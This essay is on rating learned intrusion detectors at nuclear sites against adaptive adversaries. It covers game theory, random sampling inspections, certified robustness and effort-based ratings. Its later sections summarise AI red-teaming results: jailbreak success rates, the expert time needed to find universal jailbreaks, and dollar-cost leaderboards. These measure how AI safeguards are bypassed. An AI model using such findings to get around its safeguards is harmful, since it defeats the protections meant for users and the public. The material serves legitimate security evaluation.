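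In a zero-sum game, targets that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender, so ties between them are harmless. The attacker's mistakes also can't hurt a defender who plays the minimax mix. But in the game that Rahman and colleagues studied, a moderately confused attacker did the most damage.

### The list of strategies

Adding an option for the intruder can only lower the value of the game or leave it unchanged, as with the lowest score in a vulnerability assessment. Suppose both settings detect a third approach with probability 0.20. No mix of settings can then guarantee more than 0.20, but a defender who left that approach off the list would still calculate 0.74.

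Heasler and colleagues accept that a real adversary has infinitely many configurations, but they use a finite number to simplify the problem. For a magnitude such as size, a few evenly spaced values may represent the whole range well, but the inputs to a learned detector have no such scale.

Even a complete list can be too long to search directly. In *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs*, Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi (2025) study a defender who turns sensors to face different directions while an intruder picks a path. Ten sensors with four directions each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint settings. Their algorithm keeps separate weights for each sensor, so it updates 40 numbers each round instead of about a million, and they prove that it approaches the solution. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) study a related problem, random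 screening at places such as airports. They prove that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

A solution to Bhargav and colleagues' game need not give the highest detection probability that the defender can guarantee, because their defender minimises the average logarithm of the miss probability, plus costs. They use the logarithm to keep the arithmetic stable. Suppose two routines have equal costs. One misses the intruder with probability 0.001 on half the nights and 0.5 on the rest, while the other always misses with probability 0.1. The first has the lower average logarithm, but it misses 25% of intruders, compared with 10% for the second.

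Researchers have applied game theory to physical protection at nuclear sites, though the published cases use fictional facilities. *Game theoretic analysis of physical protection system design* models a saboteur who knows everything about a small reactor and adjusts his plan to each upgrade. These assumptions can lead to a conservative design. *Game Theoretic Modeling of Physical Protection System Design Encompassing Insider Threat Analysis* models insiders in a similar way, using travel times and the probability that each step goes undetected. Games like these can find the adversary's best route for given detection probabilities. If one of those probabilities is an average over versions of a tactic, the solution will contain the same average.

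The theory can still apply when there are infinitely many inputs, although some games with infinitely many options have no value because it matters who commits first. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that, under mild technical conditions, a game between a classifier and an adversary has a value if both can choose at random and the adversary can move each input only a limited distance. The game also has a least favourable distribution, though the defender may only have mixes that come arbitrarily close to optimal.

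Their toy problem has two classifiers, each of which is right three quarters of the time without an adversary. If the defender commits to either one, the adversary can make it wrong every time. Tossing a coin to choose between them limits the error rate to three quarters. The adversary has to choose at random as well, because a defender who knew which way the adversary moved the inputs could reduce the error rate to one half.

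*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) showed that no stable solution exists if both sides must choose without randomness, and that some random mix of classifiers outperforms any fixed classifier. On small colour photographs, the paper's random mix classified 55% correctly under an adaptive attack, compared with 42% for a model trained on adversarially altered images.

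The limit on distance is a serious restriction for a perimeter, where an intruder doesn't need to keep his changes small. The theorem also proves only that a value exists, and finding it for a particular detector would still require searching all the inputs within that distance.

### Keeping the setting hidden

The defender doesn't have to hide the mix, because an intruder who knows that the defender uses A 40% of the time still faces a detection probability of 0.74. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks*, a 2025 paper on defence against drones, argues that it is safer to assume such a well-informed attacker. Underestimating the attacker can have severe consequences, whereas if he knows less than assumed, the defence may be less efficient than it could have been, but the damage won't exceed what the model predicts.

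The defender does have to hide tonight's setting. An intruder who can see it will use approach 2 against A and approach 1 against B, which gives a detection probability of

0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.56.

That is worse than always using B. If the intruder has a chance h of finding out the setting, the mix gives a detection probability of 0.74 − 0.18h, which is higher than B's 0.60 only when h is below about 78%. A site where h is higher than that should always use B.

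This kind of secrecy can work for some security measures. Los Angeles International Airport used a program called ARMOR to randomise its security. Pita, Jain and colleagues justify this in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* by pointing out that adversaries can observe and exploit patterns. Whether secrecy works for sensors depends on the equipment. An intruder may be able to see which way a camera is pointing but not which software is processing the picture.

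A site with a learned detector could train several models and choose one at random each night. Even an intruder with copies of all of them wouldn't know which one was running. But mixing helps only if the models have different weaknesses. Suppose setting B detected the two approaches with probabilities 0.90 and 0.55, instead of 0.60 and 0.90. Both settings would then be weak against approach 2, and no mix could guarantee more than 0.55. Models trained on the same recordings may well share weaknesses.

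Randomness can even help an intruder who gets several tries. If the defender draws a new setting for each try and the detection probability is 0.74, the sensor has a 0.74⁵, or about 22%, chance of detecting all five of five independent tries. An intruder who can keep trying after being detected therefore has about a 78% chance of getting past at least once in five tries. A detector with no randomness always gives the same result for exactly the same input, so repeating a failed attempt gains nothing.

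Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested this on an image classifier that uses random numbers. A version that used the same random numbers every time withstood repeated attempts better. They conclude that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust defence. This doesn't contradict the proof by Pinot and colleagues, in which the attacker doesn't get repeated tries at the same input. Lucas and colleagues assume that tries take little effort and carry little risk, as they might for someone sending files to a filter. At a guarded fence, a failed try usually ends the attack, so choosing the setting at random is more useful there.

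### Detectors that expect evasion

To solve any of these games, the defender has to know how the detector responds to each strategy. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) shows what can happen when the defender knows the usual signals but ignores the adversary. The detector uses the known distributions of normal and abnormal messages and the classical Neyman-Pearson method to detect as many abnormal messages as it can within a limit on false alarms. An attacker who knows the rule then alters the messages, incurring a penalty of λ for each unit of distortion.

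Let D₀ be the detection rate without an attacker. Their solution implies that the rate for a detector that ignores him is

D = D₀e^(−1/λ) / (D₀e^(−1/λ) + 1 − D₀).

With D₀ at 0.95, D is 0.87 when λ is 1 and 0.11 when λ is 0.2. D falls to zero as the penalty for distortion approaches zero. The detector and its test results on unaltered messages are the same in each case, so those results do not reveal the drop.

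A detector designed to account for the attacker does better, though not as well as one that faces no attacker. If intrusions are rare and the attacker can distort messages without penalty, even this detector never raises an alarm. This result may be too pessimistic for a perimeter, because the attacker in this version of the game can also alter the normal messages. An intruder has little control over the rabbits and rain that a sensor picks up when he isn't there.

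Hu and colleagues contrast their approach, which needs a model of the signals, with machine learning, which works from data. An engineer can work out the signal distributions for a microwave link largely from physics. For a camera whose images are processed by a trained model, the distributions have to come from tests of each way of crossing, and nobody has tested the ways missing from the list.

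Bhargav and colleagues offer a partial remedy for unknown detection probabilities. Their defender starts with an estimate and improves it after each intrusion, using the intruder's path and the sensors' responses. A nuclear site has almost no real intrusions to learn from, so it would have to use staged ones, in which testers would again choose the inputs. The method also assumes that a sensor has one fixed probability of detecting an intruder at any place it covers, regardless of how he moves or what he looks like. A learned detector that always misses certain inputs doesn't have such a probability.

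## Can a guarantee cover inputs that nobody has listed?

A detection probability can hold for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried, if it comes from a random draw by the defender that the adversary can't predict. The defender can choose between detector settings at random, but first has to know how each setting performs against each of the adversary's approaches. An inspector who checks items at random needs to know much less.

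### Checking 45 items out of 100

Suppose a store holds 100 sealed containers of plutonium, and the operator has secretly emptied five. An inspector has time to open 45. If she always opens the same 45 and the operator knows which ones, he will have emptied five of the others, and she will never catch him.

If she draws the 45 at random, it makes no difference which five he chose. The first emptied container is among the 55 she leaves shut with probability 55/100. If it is, the second is among the remaining 54 shut containers out of 99, and so on. The chance that she opens none of the five is

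55/100 × 54/99 × 53/98 × 52/97 × 51/96 ≈ 0.046,

so she opens at least one of them with probability 0.954. There are about 75 million ways to pick five containers out of 100, and the probability is the same for all of them. The inspector doesn't have to guess how the operator chooses.

The IAEA uses this kind of sampling in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Rudolf Avenhaus has worked on the mathematics for decades, first with Morton Canty and later with Thomas Krieger. In *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish such inspections from quality control, where nobody chooses the defects strategically.

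To set the sample size, the IAEA works out how many items an operator would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity, roughly enough material for one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, so if each container holds 1.6 kilograms, he has to empty five. With N items, m of them falsified, and an acceptable miss probability of β, the sample size is approximately

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/m)).

With β at 0.05, the approximation gives 45.07, which rounds up to 46, while the exact calculation gives 45. The approximation is never more than three items too high in cases that matter for safeguards, according to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

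The guarantee depends on m, which the operator can influence. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* points out that real items differ in mass. If four of the containers held 2 kilograms each, the operator could empty only those, and the probability of opening at least one would fall to 0.913. The inspector's list also has to be complete, because a container that isn't on it can't be in the sample. Dresher (1962) warned in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* that someone might tamper with the population from which the inspector draws the sample.

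A more serious problem is that 0.954 is only the chance of selecting an emptied container. The inspector also has to recognise that it was emptied, and the operator may have refilled it with something designed to fool her instrument. If each check recognises a falsified container with probability 0.5, independently of the others, the overall detection probability is 0.72. It falls to 0.21 if each check has a probability of 0.1, and to zero if the instrument always misses that kind of falsification. Avenhaus and Krieger's models allow for such misses, but take their probability as given.

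The operator can also take a little from every container, say 5% from each of the 100, which again adds up to 8 kilograms. The inspector weighs 45 of them with a random error of 2%, and raises an alarm if any is more than 10% short. Each weighing then has less than a 1% chance of raising the alarm, and the whole inspection has about a 24% chance. But if she averages the 45 shortfalls, the random errors largely cancel, and a 5% shortage is obvious. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* studies a similar combined test because it detects small falsifications spread over many items better than separate tests do.

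The random draw therefore protects the inspector no matter which containers the adversary falsifies, but not against every method of falsifying them, so she still needs a list of methods.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing uses random noise to protect a detector against small changes to a picture. Suppose each number in the picture runs from 0 to 1. When a picture arrives, the detector makes many copies of it and adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation s, to every number in each copy. It then runs the trained model on all the copies and returns the most common answer.

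Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this gives. Let p be the probability that the model answers "person" on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the vote also comes out as "person" for every picture whose distance from the original is less than

R = s × Φ⁻¹(p).

With s at 0.5 and p at 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. The same expression estimated the distance to the nearest error for a model with a nearly flat boundary. For the vote, it is proven to hold for a boundary of any shape.

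To see why, suppose an adversary changes the picture by a distance c. The noisy copies now cluster around a slightly different point, so the share that the model calls "person" may fall. How far it falls depends on where the model's errors are. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a given p, the worst possible arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to the change. In that case the share falls to

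Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − c/s).

In the example, a change of 0.5 can't bring the share below 91%. A change of 1.16 could bring it down to 50%, where the vote is tied.

Sampling is enough here because the trials only have to estimate p, not find the inputs that an adversary would pick. Estimating p takes a reasonable number of trials because the model's answer on a noisy copy isn't a rare event. The theorem then covers every picture within the radius, including those that no trial produced. The model itself may still have failures very close to the original picture, but if they are rare among the noisy copies, they get too few votes to change the result.

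To certify a picture, Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the model's most common answer, and another 100,000 to estimate how often the model gives it. They then use a lower confidence limit in place of p. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, R is about 1.15 instead of 1.16. There is at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is too large. This holds for any picture the adversary supplies, because the computer draws the noise afterwards.

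*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) instead offers a guarantee that relies on randomness in the environment. It calculates a lower limit on the probability that a model's answer stays the same under random noise with a known distribution. With a 99.99% guarantee, it could certify changes up to about 75% larger than a worst-case method could. As with other probabilistic standards, the guarantee doesn't apply if an adversary chooses the noise.

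Smoothing makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures, because it has to recognise people through heavy noise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier got 67% of pictures right with s at 0.25, but only 44% with s at 1. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts the time by nearly a factor of ten. A vote without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. A site could treat those cases as alarms, but it would then get more nuisance alarms.

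*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also applies smoothing, in this case to a network intrusion detector. In every test, the detector withstood attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that margin comes from counting only inputs that the detector classified correctly before the attack. The attacks were also designed against a different model, so an adaptive attack might have narrowed the margin further.

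### Proof without sampling

Formal verification does not rely on chance. The user specifies a network, a range for each number in the input and a property of the output, such as "the score for 'person' stays above the score for 'background'". A program then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in those ranges, or to find an input that violates it.

Most of these programs calculate limits on what each layer of the network can produce, given the limits on the layer before. At first, the limits are often too loose to prove anything useful. Suppose the score for "person" is 2x and the score for "background" is x, where x lies between 2 and 5. "Person" always scores higher, but the separate limits don't prove it, because they show only that "person" scores at least 4 and "background" at most 5. If the program splits the range at 3.5, "person" scores at least 4 and "background"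 at most 3.5 in the lower half, while "person" scores at least 7 and "background" at most 5 in the upper half. Together, these limits prove that "person" always scores higher. A real network may need an enormous number of splits. Weng and colleagues note that finding the smallest input change that alters the answer of a common type of network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

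The programs have nevertheless become quite capable. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the best one settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, though some of its cases allowed changes to only a single pixel. The competition's entrants also proposed many of the cases and voted on which to include, so a score of 94% doesn't mean the program could verify 94% of the networks people use.

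A claimed proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check.

Another approach is to design the network so that proofs are easy. If its output can never change by more than the input does, a picture whose score is 0.5 above the boundary can't cross it after any change smaller than 0.5. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks of this type with up to two billion parameters.

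The usual measure for all these methods is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the system gets right and can also prove safe against every change up to a stated size. Some of the best recent results, with the 2019 smoothing result for comparison, are:

| Method | Pictures | Changes covered | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | Distance up to 1 | 57% | 37% |
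| Network design, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | Distance up to 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Network design, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | Distance up to 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Network design, Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Distance up to 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Verification, Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Each number by up to 2 out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Verification, Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Each number by up to 8 out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

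The 2019 smoothing result is still well ahead of the 2026 network at a distance of 1, but its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong for each picture, while the network's guarantee is certain. Proof is also much harder to get than resistance to known attacks. With changes of the size in the last row, the best model in *RobustBench* withstands the standard attacks on about twice as many pictures as have a proof.

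Like accuracy under chosen changes, certified accuracy is an average over test pictures, so an adversary may be able to pick a picture that has no guarantee.

A certificate for a live picture is even less informative, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same for nearby inputs, not that it is correct. If a detector mistakes an intruder for background, the picture may still receive a certificate, which means the detector would also miss him in slightly different pictures. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to decide where to search, so they would share certificates only with people who have trusted access to the model.

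### An intruder changes the scene

All of these results cover small changes to the numbers in a picture, but an intruder changes what is in front of the camera. Suppose he takes up an area 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, which is 12,000 numbers in colour. If he puts on a slightly darker coat and trousers that change each of those numbers by 0.1, the new picture is

0.1 × √12,000 ≈ 11

away from the old one. That is more than nine times the radius of 1.16 in the smoothing example, for a change that would hardly matter to a guard. The detector may well recognise him in both outfits, but the certificate for one doesn't cover the other.

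Moving the camera has a similar effect, because it changes nearly every number at once. One set of cases in the 2026 competition tests whether a classifier of indoor objects keeps its answer when the camera moves. Typical limits are a hundredth of a millimetre of movement and 0.00025 degrees of rotation, which is much less than a camera on a pole moves in the wind.

Cullen and colleagues say the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. Researchers have responded by adapting the certificates, and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions of smoothing for rotation, translation and some other changes in what a picture shows. For rotation, the defender can randomise the angle instead of the pixel values, so the certificate covers a range of angles. This works for changes that a few numbers can describe,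 but few of an intruder's choices are that simple.

Patches are closer to something a person could bring to a fence. A patch is a region of limited size, anywhere in the picture, where the adversary can set the pixels however he likes. A defence called PatchCleanser classifies the picture several times, each time with a mask over a different part. The masks are arranged so that at least one hides the patch wherever it is. If the answers disagree, the system tests each minority answer by adding a second mask, and accepts that answer only if no second mask changes it.

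If the model classifies the original picture correctly under every pair of masks, it also classifies the attacked picture correctly when a mask hides the patch, and adding a second mask doesn't change its answer. A wrong answer under any other first mask can't stay the same under every second mask, because one of them hides the patch and restores the right answer. The guarantee therefore covers all possible patterns in the patch, even though nobody has listed them.

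According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, with 83.9% accuracy on unchanged pictures. Its results depend heavily on the image classifier it uses. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of traffic signs with one network and 4.8% with another, because the networks had never trained on masked pictures. After they did, the figures rose to 53.5% and 60.0% for patches covering 2.4% of the picture. The researchers inserted all the patches digitally, so the experiment didn't test printed patches in front of a camera.

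The size limit is a problem for a perimeter, where nothing forces an intruder to keep a patch to 2% of the picture. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), the certified accuracy of one defence fell considerably as the patch grew. *CertMask* (2025), which aims to cover all patch positions with less computation, leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work. Masks also suit traffic signs better than distant people. An intruder far from the camera may fill less than 2% of the picture, so a mask large enough to cover the patch could hide him too. The model would then correctly detect only background, and the system couldn't certify that it would detect him.

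Verification researchers have tried using a second network to describe the scene. In one set of competition cases, a generator network draws a road picture, 32 or 64 pixels wide, from five numbers. One number sets the distance to a vehicle ahead, and the other four control the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verification program has to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance for every combination of the five numbers within small ranges.

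A similar generator for a perimeter could draw people at different distances, in different postures and in different weather. A proof would then cover changes to the scene, including combinations no tester had tried. But it would cover only pictures the generator can draw, and the generator learns from recordings that somebody chose. If no recording showed a certain way of crossing, the generator might never draw it, and the proof would not show whether the detector would catch it.

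## What should an assessment of a learned sensor report?

When assessors rate a fence or a wall at a nuclear site, they state how the adversary gets through it. In a sample table of made-up data, Byrum and colleagues credit a chain-link fence with 10 seconds of delay against hand tools and a concrete wall with 120 seconds against explosives. Their sample table for sensor tests gives the number of tests and failures, a low value, a high value and a best estimate, but has no column for how the testers crossed or what they knew about the sensor. The IAEA likewise defines a barrier's delay as the time needed to defeat it with a specific set of tools, but gives a sensor a percentage with a confidence level.

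The simplest improvement would be to give sensors the missing columns.

### Tables and curves

For an invented camera with a trained model, the table might look like this:

| Way of crossing | Intruder knows nothing about the sensor | Intruder knows its type and position | Intruder has practised on a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Crawling | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

An analyst would pick the column that matches the design basis threat and use its lowest figure, which is 0.20 if the defined adversary could obtain a copy and 0.85 if he could learn only the sensor's type and position.

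The first two columns need a set of trials for each cell, and five ways of crossing, four kinds of weather and three levels of knowledge would make 60 cells. The figures in those columns are still averages over many versions of each tactic. The last column depends partly on which inputs a red team finds. The table also omits any way of crossing that nobody has thought of.

Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, similarly suggests that organisations publish attack success rates by type of strategy with every language model release, and review by hand any model whose rates under two test regimes differ by more than 15 percentage points. The 15-point rule would flag both rows if applied to the columns above.

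A curve can show more than three columns can. It plots detection probability against attacker effort, meaning the time, money, knowledge and number of tries that an adversary spends looking for an input that the detector misses. Suppose detector A always misses 2% of the ways of crossing in the test distribution and always catches the rest. An intruder tries ways at random on an exact copy, stops when one gets past, and reproduces it at the fence. If none of his n practice tries works, he crosses in some new random way. The chance that A detects him is then

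0.98^(n+1).

Detector B catches every kind of crossing with probability 0.95, and its misses come from electrical noise, so practice doesn't help.

| Practice tries | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

A would win a conventional test, but B is better against anyone who gets even two practice tries.

Published figures often give only one point on such a curve. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, reports the chance that an attacker breaks a model's safeguards in one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, it is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 51% against the first model and 95% against the second. But real attackers learn from their failures,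 and some attacks fail every time, so testers have to measure the rest of the curve.

Measuring how long an adversary needs to find a miss is a lot of work. Suppose six red teams each search a detector for up to 40 hours. Four of them find a miss that they can reproduce, after 3, 8, 20 and 31 hours, and the other two find nothing. Plotted against hours of search, the share of teams without a miss falls in steps from one to a third, and the curve has to stop at 40 hours. It took 142 hours of skilled work to produce, covers one version of the software, and rests on only six teams. It also doesn't show how long an adversary with less skill or better tools would need.

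### The lowest value found and the lowest value possible

A shorter report could give only the lowest detection probability found and a description of the search. This requires fresh trials of the weakest input, because the lowest of many small-sample estimates is partly due to chance. The main weakness of such a report is that a poor search makes a sensor look better. A sensor with a lowest value of 0.85 after an afternoon of searching may be no better than one with 0.20 after 142 hours, but a buyer who saw only the two values would choose the first.

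A mathematical proof can supply a lower limit on the detection rate for a defined set of inputs. Suppose a proof shows that a detector recognises at least 60% of recorded walkers however an adversary changes the brightness of the picture, within stated limits. A search within the same limits finds changes that reduce the share to 75%. The true worst case is then between 60% and 75%. Giving both figures is more honest than giving either alone, because the gap between them shows how much is still unknown about the worst case. But neither figure covers an intruder who changes his posture. A reader who sees "at least 60%, proven" could easily overlook that, so the assessment has to state the defined set next to the number.

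### How long would it take an expert?

Safe makers have long used effort-based ratings. UL (2009), an American safety organisation, lists the classes in UL 687, its standard for burglary-resistant safes. The letters in each class give the means of attack, and the number gives how many minutes the safe must resist it. A TL-30 safe must withstand tools for 30 minutes, and a TRTL-60X6 safe must withstand torches and tools for 60.

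For the 15-minute rating, two skilled testers attack the door with listed tools, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. The safe passes if they can't open it or make a hole of six square inches (about 39 square centimetres). The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, so a real burglary would probably take longer. The testers also have the manufacturer's drawings and can take the safe apart beforehand, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store. The rating therefore doesn't depend on the burglar not knowing the safe's design. The European counterpart, EN 1143-1, combines time and tools into one score, in which a minute with a more powerful tool counts for more.

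The rating also shows which sides of the safe were tested. UL's testers attack only the door and front face of a TL-30 safe, but all six sides of a TL-30X6. A buyer who plans to leave the back of the safe exposed can tell from the missing "X6" that UL's testers didn't attack the back for this rating.

A learned detector could have a rating of the same form, such as "40 hours, two specialists, with a copy of the model, walking and crawling only". However, a burglar has to spend his 15 minutes at every safe, perhaps with guards on their way, while someone looking for an input that a detector misses can search at home and may be able to use what he finds at every site that runs the same software. If 20 sites share a detector with a 100-hour rating, the search averages only five hours per site. A useful rating would therefore list the effort of finding the input separately from that of reproducing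 it at the fence, and include the number of sites that use the same version.

### Sandia's measure of difficulty

Wyss's method, developed at Sandia, applies effort to whole attacks by ranking scenarios according to difficulty. Wyss, Clem and colleagues proposed measuring the difficulty of the attack that suits the adversary best in *Risk-based cost-benefit analysis for security assessment problems* (2010).

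Durán, Wyss and colleagues wanted to replace system effectiveness, P_E, as a guide to spending. In *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, they explain that P_E is extremely sensitive to the adversary's strength near the system's breaking point and hardly responds to it elsewhere. Suppose a site nearly always defeats five attackers and nearly always loses to eight. P_E barely changes if the official threat rises from two attackers to five, but drops to nearly zero if it rises from five to eight, although the site is the same. A learned detector's detection probability can be similarly sensitive to whether the intruder has found an input the detector misses.

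Durán and colleagues instead look for what they call the threshold threat, the least capable adversary who would still have a good chance of success. They score what he needs on 12 factors. Six concern preparation, such as the number of people and the availability of tools, and six concern the attack itself, such as ingenuity and stealth. Each factor has five levels, scored from 0, for something within reach of the general population, to 4, for something that usually takes elite forces or the support of a state. The difficulty of the attack is

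√(sum of the squares of the 12 scores).

A hypothetical attack that depends on getting past a learned detector scores 3 for ingenuity, 2 for stealth, 1 on six other factors and 0 on the rest. Its difficulty is √(9 + 4 + 6) = √19, or about 4.4. If someone publishes an input that the detector misses, the score for ingenuity may fall to 0, which would reduce the difficulty to √10, or about 3.2.

A manager with several sites can compare the easiest attack at each and spend money on the site where that attack is easiest. Durán and colleagues also scored 14 attack scenarios for a generic small reactor. Most of those that could melt the core were very difficult, and a simple design change to the reactor building would fix one that was only moderately difficult. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* uses the same combination of scenario, difficulty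 and consequence for other facilities.

The scores are better for ranking attacks than for measuring the differences between them. An attack that scores 4 on one factor and 0 on the rest has a difficulty of 4, as does one that scores 2 on four factors. It isn't obvious that recruiting one elite specialist is as hard as meeting four moderate requirements. Durán and colleagues calibrated the levels so that the same level means roughly the same difficulty on every factor, but that doesn't establish that level 5 is twice as far from level 1 as level 3 is.

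A more basic problem with learned detectors is that experts can score only the easiest attack they know of, so a high score may just mean that nobody has searched properly for easier ones.

### Hours and dollars in AI testing

People who test the safeguards of AI models have started to report effort too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. This took 10 minutes for one leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. A pass/fail test would have given both systems the same result, because the institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

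But one rating may not cover a whole system. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, contrasts five hours to jailbreak a model for one category of request with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Similarly, a detector might take a week to beat by walking but an hour by crawling, so each tactic needs its own figure.

Other assessments measure the attacker's effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. Two of the four models tested resisted, and the other two could each be jailbroken for under $300. Using dollar amounts makes it easier to compare a human search with an automated one, but the finding that a model resisted is informative only alongside the amount the testers spent.

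A third proposal is to grade each successful attack instead of the system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants to rate each jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The proposal is modeled on CVSS, the scoring system that software companies use for security flaws. An assessor could grade a detector's misses similarly, since a way of evading the detector that works only at one spot in heavy rain is less serious than one that works anywhere.

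These schemes come from companies, research groups and a testing institute, and they concern language models. FAR.AI has also published a minimum standard for safeguards, but it is based on defences that developers already use. In the nuclear field, the sample table by Byrum and colleagues isn't binding either, so a site could add columns for tactics, knowledge and effort without waiting for regulations to change.

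### Ratings that expire

The 10-minute result shows one way an effort rating can become outdated. The expert used a weakness that was already public, so someone else had done most of the work. Once an input that a detector misses is public, finding it takes almost no effort, whatever the rating was.

Search can also get easier before anyone publishes anything. In 2026, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This evidence is indirect, because attacking computers is a different task from finding inputs that a camera misses. But it suggests that skills only a few well-guarded systems have today could be available to almost anyone within months. Some of those skills, such as writing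 and running search programs, would be useful against a detector.

A rating for a learned detector should carry a date and a list of the search tools the testers used, and the site should repeat the search at set intervals, because better tools shorten the search. If the time needed for a search halved every six months, for example, a rating of 100 hours would fall to about an hour and a half after three years. That rate is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for perimeter sensors. A safe's rating changes much more slowly, because drills and torches change more slowly than search tools.

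Defenders can also increase the effort an attack takes. The AI Security Institute credits extra layers of safeguards and faster repair of weaknesses with much of the increase from minutes to hours. But a site that updates its detector needs a new rating, since the old rating applies to the old version.

### What if the learned layer is much worse than its average?

An assessment can also report how much its conclusion depends on the learned sensor. Suppose an intruder has to pass two independent layers, a learned detector and a conventional sensor, each with a detection probability of 0.9. The chance that at least one detects him is

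1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

If he has chosen an input that the learned layer detects with probability 0.2, the figure is

1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92.

If the assessor assumes the learned layer detects nothing, the design's detection probability is 0.90. A site that needs 0.90 can therefore accept the design without determining how well that layer detects inputs chosen by an adversary, but one that needs 0.95 has to show that the layer detects such inputs at least half the time.

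This reasoning fails if one input defeats both layers. If the same crossing cuts the conventional sensor's detection probability to 0.3, the combined figure is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, and if both layers always miss it, the figure is zero. Assuming that the learned layer detects nothing still gives 0.90, which is too high in both cases because it is the conventional sensor's average. Before relying on the calculation, testers should try each layer on the inputs that defeat the other.

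Byrum and colleagues already recommend sensitivity analysis, which varies a model's inputs to see which ones matter. In their imaginary facility, the responders' accuracy with their weapons explained 51% of the variation in P_E, and the P_D of the perimeter zone explained another 22%. But the analysis only tests the range of values the analyst enters. If P_D varies between 0.85 and 0.95 in the model, the results don't show what would happen at 0.2.

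### When one average is enough

The ordinary average is still useful. It is probably the best figure for finding faults, because a loose cable or a badly aimed antenna doesn't adapt to the test. Suppose a sensor with a true detection probability of 0.95 detects only 22 of 30 standard crossings this month. The chance of a result that bad is less than one in 10,000 if nothing has changed, so a technician should look for a fault. The IAEA wants sites to test all their equipment at least once a year, and its operability tests only confirm that the equipment works, without any attempt to defeat it.

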